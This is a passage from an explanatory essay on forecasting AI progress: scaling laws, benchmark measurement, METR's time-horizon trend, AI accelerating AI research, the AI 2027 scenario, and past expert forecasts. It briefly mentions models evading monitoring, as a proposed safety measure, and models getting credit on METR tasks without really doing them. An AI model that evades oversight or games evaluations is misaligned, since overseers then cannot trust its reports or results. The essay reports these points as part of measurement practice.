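The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, which is the measure that scaling laws predict. It still gets the question wrong because the probability of one tempting alternative has risen even more. To predict the score, a forecaster would need to know how the probability of each option, right or wrong, changes with scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answer and to the wrong ones usually rise together, perhaps because a larger model is better at recognising plausible answers. But for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

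Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Ordinary measurement errors tend to cancel because some are too high and others too low, but nothing guarantees that a shift of probability between wrong options on one question will be offset by an opposite shift on another. Such a shift changes the score only if one of the wrong options is close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score gives partial credit, but it also depends on the wrong options, so it did not restore the lost correlation.

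The team suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but left open whether anyone could extend such trends reliably. The models they studied were also small by current standards. Many of today's tests ask for a program or a proof, which can go wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, so there is little reason to expect scores on those tests to be easier to predict from loss.

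### What prediction achieves now

Predicting task scores is still much less reliable than predicting loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for tasks as "substantially noisier and less reliable", citing, among other work, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho. Researchers have tried predicting loss from computing power, then using the loss to predict the score. They have also tried forecasting only the groups of tasks they identify as behaving predictably.

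*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), one of the better recent results, forecasts a model's accuracy with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. The network continues the accuracy curve using the scores so far and the losses on individual tokens rather than their average. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data. As models grew, accuracy levelled off on some tasks and fell on others, which no single simple formula can capture.

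A forecast that is off by two points can still help a developer decide whether to continue a run. But the method relies on a model's earlier scores, so if the model has scored zero on a task so far, the curve gives little sign of when that will change.

Forecasters can also combine many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model an ability c and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, and assumed that

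score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a test when its ability equals the test's difficulty. To anchor the scale, the team set d = 0 and s = 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary test with the same slope and a difficulty of 6, they would score 1% and 3%. The improvement in ability is the same, but on the harder test both models appear to fail. The team therefore warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

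On this scale the best models improved almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. A forecast made from the data up to September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model. So the combined trend held up quite well through a major change in method, better than most forecasts of single abilities have.

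A single score for overall ability still doesn't show how well a model will do on a particular kind of task, which is often what people most want to know. Claude models did better on a software benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that used images. Underestimating a model's software skill matters a great deal to someone worried about AI-written malware.

### Loss and ability since GPT-3.5

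In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, so researchers can compare loss and ability over four years. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use loss to track progress and set shared safety limits.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of 40% (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. A rise from 40% to 47% gives no sign that a model will be able to settle open problems.

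The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would appear at which loss, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Nobody can check every private guess, but the public forecasts support his claim. In his own post, Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but that phrase could describe almost any ability.

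The timing was surprising too. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about seven years.

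In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence that pretraining had not reached a plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a small body of its own code, and the models did not all split text into tokens in the same way. A problem of that kind could distort the size of the change, but it would have to be very large to account for all of it.

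A scaling law relates loss to computing power, but forecasts usually have to include a date. To derive a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to assume how much computing power developers will use and that they will keep using it in the same way. The second assumption has been badly wrong in the past few years.

### Reward training and computing time

Loss also does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but different scores on the composite index, as did Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140.

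This is one of three objections Kaplan raises to a safety limit based on loss. According to oaoage's summary, he also thinks developers could shift the loss by changing how they train or test, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He prefers to combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

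Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can improve models. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* judged that adding more reinforcement learning was helping more than adding more pretraining. It cited o3, which OpenAI had trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. Five months later, Ord (2025) argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He thought most of its benefit comes from letting a model make good use of longer chains of reasoning, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

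Giving a model 100 times as much computing time per answer often raises its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 20% to 80%. In the data Ord examined, increasing reinforcement learning by the same factor raised scores only half as much, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

From this, and from the apparent stall in pretraining, Ord concluded that progress would be slower than many people expected. Part of his analysis may well be right, since longer reasoning accounts for a lot of recent progress. But his forecast also depended on pretraining staying stalled, and a few months later OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than ever.

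### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to do more with the same computing power by improving the network's design, the training procedure and the data. The constants a and b in a scaling law come from one combination of these, so the old curve no longer applies when that combination improves.

Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of these improvements from their ability scale. They compared models that Meta had trained in different sizes with the same recipe, so that differences in ability mostly reflected computing power. Ability rose by about 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power, or 0.39 for a tenfold increase. They also found that the best models had been gaining about 0.297 a year beyond what their computing power explained. A gain of 0.297 from computing power alone would require about six times as much computing power (e^(0.297/0.168)), so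 the computing power needed to reach a given ability was falling about sixfold a year.

The estimate rests on three groups of models, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the group. Over three years, the central estimate compounds to a factor of 216, while the extremes give 1 and 125,000. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips a company would own in 2029 would be very unsure what the company could train on them.

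Small experiments may not settle the matter, because some improvements only help at large scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, those gains come to a bit less than a factor of two a year, well below the estimate of six. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests were different and the leading companies have private methods.

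Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that saves 10% in a small run might be four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who tested it only on small models would probably discard it.

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that outsiders have misjudged the role of algorithms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of the latest gains to them, 自由時報 reported in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Epoch AI warns in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that rules based on training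 compute rely on an increasingly unreliable proxy for what a model can do.

### Why progress sped up

Even a trend in ability itself, which reflects all of these causes, is hard to extend without knowing which of them is driving it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup came around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in 2025, and many readers of METR's assessment attributed this to AI systems helping with the research.

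The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this explanation in a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of short posts. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The trend was roughly a straight line before and after each change. If both companies had one speed-up of similar size, the simplest explanation may be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

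METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacks, so the public graphs alone are a weak reason to reject METR's view. If the cause was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's models would keep improving along the new, steeper line. If the main cause is help from AI, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the line should keep getting steeper through 2027 unless a shortage of computing power or some other bottleneck slows progress.

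## Measuring ability and extending the trend

Researchers need a measure that stays the same as AI systems change to tell whether progress still follows a straight line or is getting steeper. Test scores, the most obvious measure, depend on the conditions of the test as well as the model's ability.

### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as

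Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score and θ is the model's underlying ability. The function h represents one version of one benchmark. The score also depends on p, the prompts and agent software; r, the computing budget for each attempt; and j, the judge, which may be a person, a program or another model. The last term, ε, is random error. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what affects a score and doesn't fit it to data. A rise in Y is good evidence of a rise in θ only if everything else stayed the same, but almost all of it changes over a few years.

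When METR revised its best-known test in January 2026, the same models got different results, which showed how much these conditions matter. The test measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old agent software and 78 minutes with the new, on the same tasks. Changing the tasks often made a bigger difference. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

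Scores also depend on who or what does the grading. METR has found that agents do much worse when people assess their work as a whole than when software checks it, because a program can pass every test and still be too messy to use. Costa cites a study in which the same answers received different scores after researchers replaced the language model that graded them.

Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the performance a tester got. Its size is usually unknown, because testers can't be sure they have found the best set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a rare exception. The model scored 100% with adapted software, the highest score possible, so the gap on the standard set-up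 was about 30 points.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff try to close the gap. They first run a new model on a small practice set, choose the agent software that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run it six times on each task in a different, larger set. Keeping the sets separate prevents them from tuning the software to the test. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model got credit without really doing the task, and check that it had enough computing time. The process takes at least one or two weeks per model.

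If testers get better at elicitation every year, some of the apparent progress in models will really be progress in testing.

Saturation causes a different problem, which careful testing can't fix. Suppose a model gets 98 of 100 questions right and its successor gets 99. Luck or a mistake in the answer key could explain the difference. The successor might be slightly or enormously better, and the test can't distinguish the two.

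When researchers move to a harder test, forecasters have to join the new results to the old ones. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions of its test. One doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Someone who added the new results to the old ones without adjusting for this difference would see progress speed up, partly because the test had changed. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31 models measured on both versions.

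### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders usually cannot test a company's strongest models, because the company has not released them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that leaving these models out can change the shape of a trend. Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and continued at the old rate before and after it. He argues that the graph shows a lasting acceleration when the unreleased models are included.

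Time horizons are also missing for some released models. In mid-2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had none, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from the computing power used in training, but found that the public data could not support such a forecast. His audit covers 62 systems up to August 2026, including closed systems and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download.

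| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Only seven systems have both figures. They come from a narrow period and differ in much more than computing power, so a line fitted to them would not show what caused the improvement.

Most of the evidence also comes from METR, whose time horizons make up 52 (73%) of the 71 substantive quantitative findings in the audit. That number matches two figures, at 50% and 80% success, for each of the 26 systems. Costa measures the concentration by summing the squares of the sources' shares, which gives 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the evidence is about as varied as if it came from fewer than two equally productive sources.

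The 73% describes Costa's sample, not all AI testing. He chose systems and records for a planned comparison that required time horizons. Ho and colleagues easily found scores on many other benchmarks for their ability scale. But Costa is right about the risk, because METR tested all 26 systems on much the same tasks. A flaw in those tasks would distort all the results, and there is no similar programme that could reveal it.

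### How the time horizon works

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper explains that agents often seem to fail because they cannot string together a long series of actions, rather than because they lack the skill for any single step. Task length should then be a good guide to difficulty, and METR found that the time human experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

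The January 2026 version of METR's task set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does.

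For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction becomes 1/2. To get the 80% horizon, METR finds the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's first results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a k of about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.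 Still, the calculation shows why a model with a 50% horizon of over two hours could be useless for work that has to be right nearly every time.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

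People often misread the measure in other ways. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. The people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task in much less time.

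The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, but its analysis treats every human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

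### Extending the line

METR's original finding was that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continues, the horizon after m months is

h = h₀ · 2^(m/d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. In late 2025 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Thirteen months later, with a doubling time of seven months, the figure would be 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. With a doubling time of four months it would be about 48 hours.

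Both doubling times have support in METR's data, because the result depends on which models the line is fitted to. These are METR's estimates from the revised test, with the forecast each would give over the same 13 months:

| Models included | Doubling time | Five hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 hours |

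Starting the trend line later makes it reflect recent changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models, but the line is then fitted to fewer models. Forecasters have to judge whether the last two years are a better guide to future progress than the last seven, because they can't tell from the graph alone.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following year, had one of about an hour. Models crossing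 this easier range may explain some of the fast growth since 2024, but not all of it, because horizons kept rising quickly after they had passed it.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times were too long by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong as well.

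An error in the level still shifts the forecast date for models reaching a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would be a shift of about five months if horizons double every four months, or more than eight if they double every seven.

### A forecast that looked too low within two months

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made such a forecast on January 14, 2026. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a best time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress might have been faster than the trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

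In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. Over the remaining ten months of the year, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 32 even at the slow rate of doubling every seven months, and to 68 if it doubled every four months.

But the estimate of 12 hours was very imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is almost the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Over ten months at the slow rate, 5.3 hours would grow to 14, and 66 hours to 178. Based on the score alone, Cotra's original forecast could still have been about right.

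The interval was so wide because the test was close to saturation. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's median forecast had been 24 hours, which the test as it then stood could not have confirmed.

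She changed her mind partly because of evidence from outside the test. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take people weeks or months. Although these jobs had unusually exact specifications, they made it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

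Cotra also doubts that the measure means much at that length. Ten people can't split up the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can plan a month of software work and divide it up. If most long projects break down into pieces of a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Her colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would avoid counting work that people could do in parallel.

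### Tests and ordinary work

METR published a new version of its test in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in its title that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

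Other measures suggest a similar divide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A fourth measure, which allowed no outside tools, showed no clear acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup could easily have gone undetected.

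In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in fields other than programming, but with very different time horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Forecasts for different kinds of work may therefore need different starting points, even if the growth rate is similar.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the growth rate on METR's test does not carry over to real work. He took new figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own staff's work, then estimated the same models' horizons on METR's test by converting from Epoch AI's combined index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, the one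 for OpenAI's work would be about 20 months behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag was widening.

His exact ratios are unreliable because he compares different sets of tasks and uses converted scores for models too strong for METR's older test to measure well. Four months is also a short time to judge a growth rate. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A company's own figures are a better starting point for predicting when AI will do its research. METR's figures are more useful for assessing the risk of AI finding flaws in software, since many of its tasks are of that kind.

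### When AI speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. That assumption fails if AI systems start doing a growing share of the research that improves them.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

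The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

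METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors played a part when progress first picked up in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. So METR is claiming that AI makes human researchers much faster, which is weaker than claiming that AI improves itself without them.

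Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to improve algorithms to double the growth in AI capability. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that of every 100 units of growth in a normal year, 60 come from better algorithms and 40 from extra computing power. To double growth to 200 while computing power still adds 40, algorithms must supply 160, so they have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

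Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries 2.7 times as fast takes about 7 (2.7²) times as much labour. Cotra's range of two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from their internal models.

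That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are not very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up and the square root is a convenient assumption. If labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough. But the calculation does show that help from AI would keep bending the trend upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the last, if the labour gained from each better model outweighed the growing difficulty of new ideas. Otherwise, progress would fall back towards the rate at which companies can add chips and people.

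*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding.

This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic has tied parts of its safety policy to the pace of progress. One threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle that, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers makes it less certain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible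 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that depends on a trend is only as precise as the trend's measurement, so it seems wise to set such thresholds low enough that a late or noisy estimate doesn't matter much.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, the best-known forecast to build on these trends. It is a detailed scenario covering 2025 to the end of 2027. In the scenario's last year, AI goes from fully automating programmers' work to superintelligence. The group has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

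The scenario assumes that time horizons on coding tasks grow faster than exponentially, that training compute keeps rising and that AI speeds up AI research more and more. The first assumption has a large effect on the scenario's dates. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in 40 months whether it started at five hours or at five minutes. With a constant doubling time of four months, starting at five minutes instead of five hours would delay every later milestone by about two years.

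The model's answer hardly depends on how capable AI is today, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The result comes almost entirely from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and nobody has measured that figure. At 5% the curve would take 80 months to reach infinity, and at 15% about 27. There are reasons to expect doubling times to shrink somewhat, though. If Cotra is right about long projects, going from one month to two could take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two, and help from AI would shorten the doublings further. But the data available when AI 2027 came out gave little support to the idea. METR had tried fitting a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date to models released up to March 2025, and an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

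One reader who replied to tdo's post in August 2025 noted that the scenario's graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had only reached 25 minutes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledge that the graph contained an error. The 80% horizon had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from their model.

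The corrected curve does not address Naam's separate criticism. He estimates that the horizons in the original scenario are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google find in their own work. AI 2027 could have been nearly right about METR's test and still far too optimistic about what AI can do in a research laboratory, where the scenario is set.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. They scored each one by how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, and found that progress overall had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track. In an update based on data up to July, they raised the figure to about 75%.

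Individual measures varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

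The authors graded their own predictions and had to make some awkward choices. They preferred to average within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also marked the speed-up of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. They published a spreadsheet with every prediction and its outcome, so readers can at least redo the calculations.

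At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario's final year begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so that year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the authors also found. At 75%, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They made this adjustment nine months before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without any faster growth in training compute.

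## How expert forecasts of AI have fared

The founders of AI research expected machines to match people within a few decades at most. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation.

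A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted, and machines still couldn't do most jobs by 1985, Simon's deadline. These misses gave AI forecasts a lasting reputation for hype. More recently, researchers have asked hundreds of people for forecasts with dates and probabilities, and have begun to compare those forecasts with what happened. Most of the recent forecasts about AI's abilities were too low.

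### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast the near future well held particular views about the distant future. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes.

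Participants had forecast the best AI scores on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems for school students; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. They had also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

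| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each of the four outcomes as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

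The four results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models produced them all. A forecaster who gave fast progress in language models a 5% chance could have missed on every question because of that one judgement. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives the combination a chance of about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about one in 500 for the experts. This makes the record look even worse, but it wrongly treats the outcomes as independent.

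The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' median was 60 times.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is limited evidence for relying on trend lines, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions.

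Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps any error that most people share.

The two groups also disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 0.4% and domain experts at 3%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The experts' better results on the AI questions give little reason to trust their higher estimate more, because the correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of long-run risk was close to zero for every risk that the Forecasting Research Institute examined. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm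 by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Open problems in mathematics

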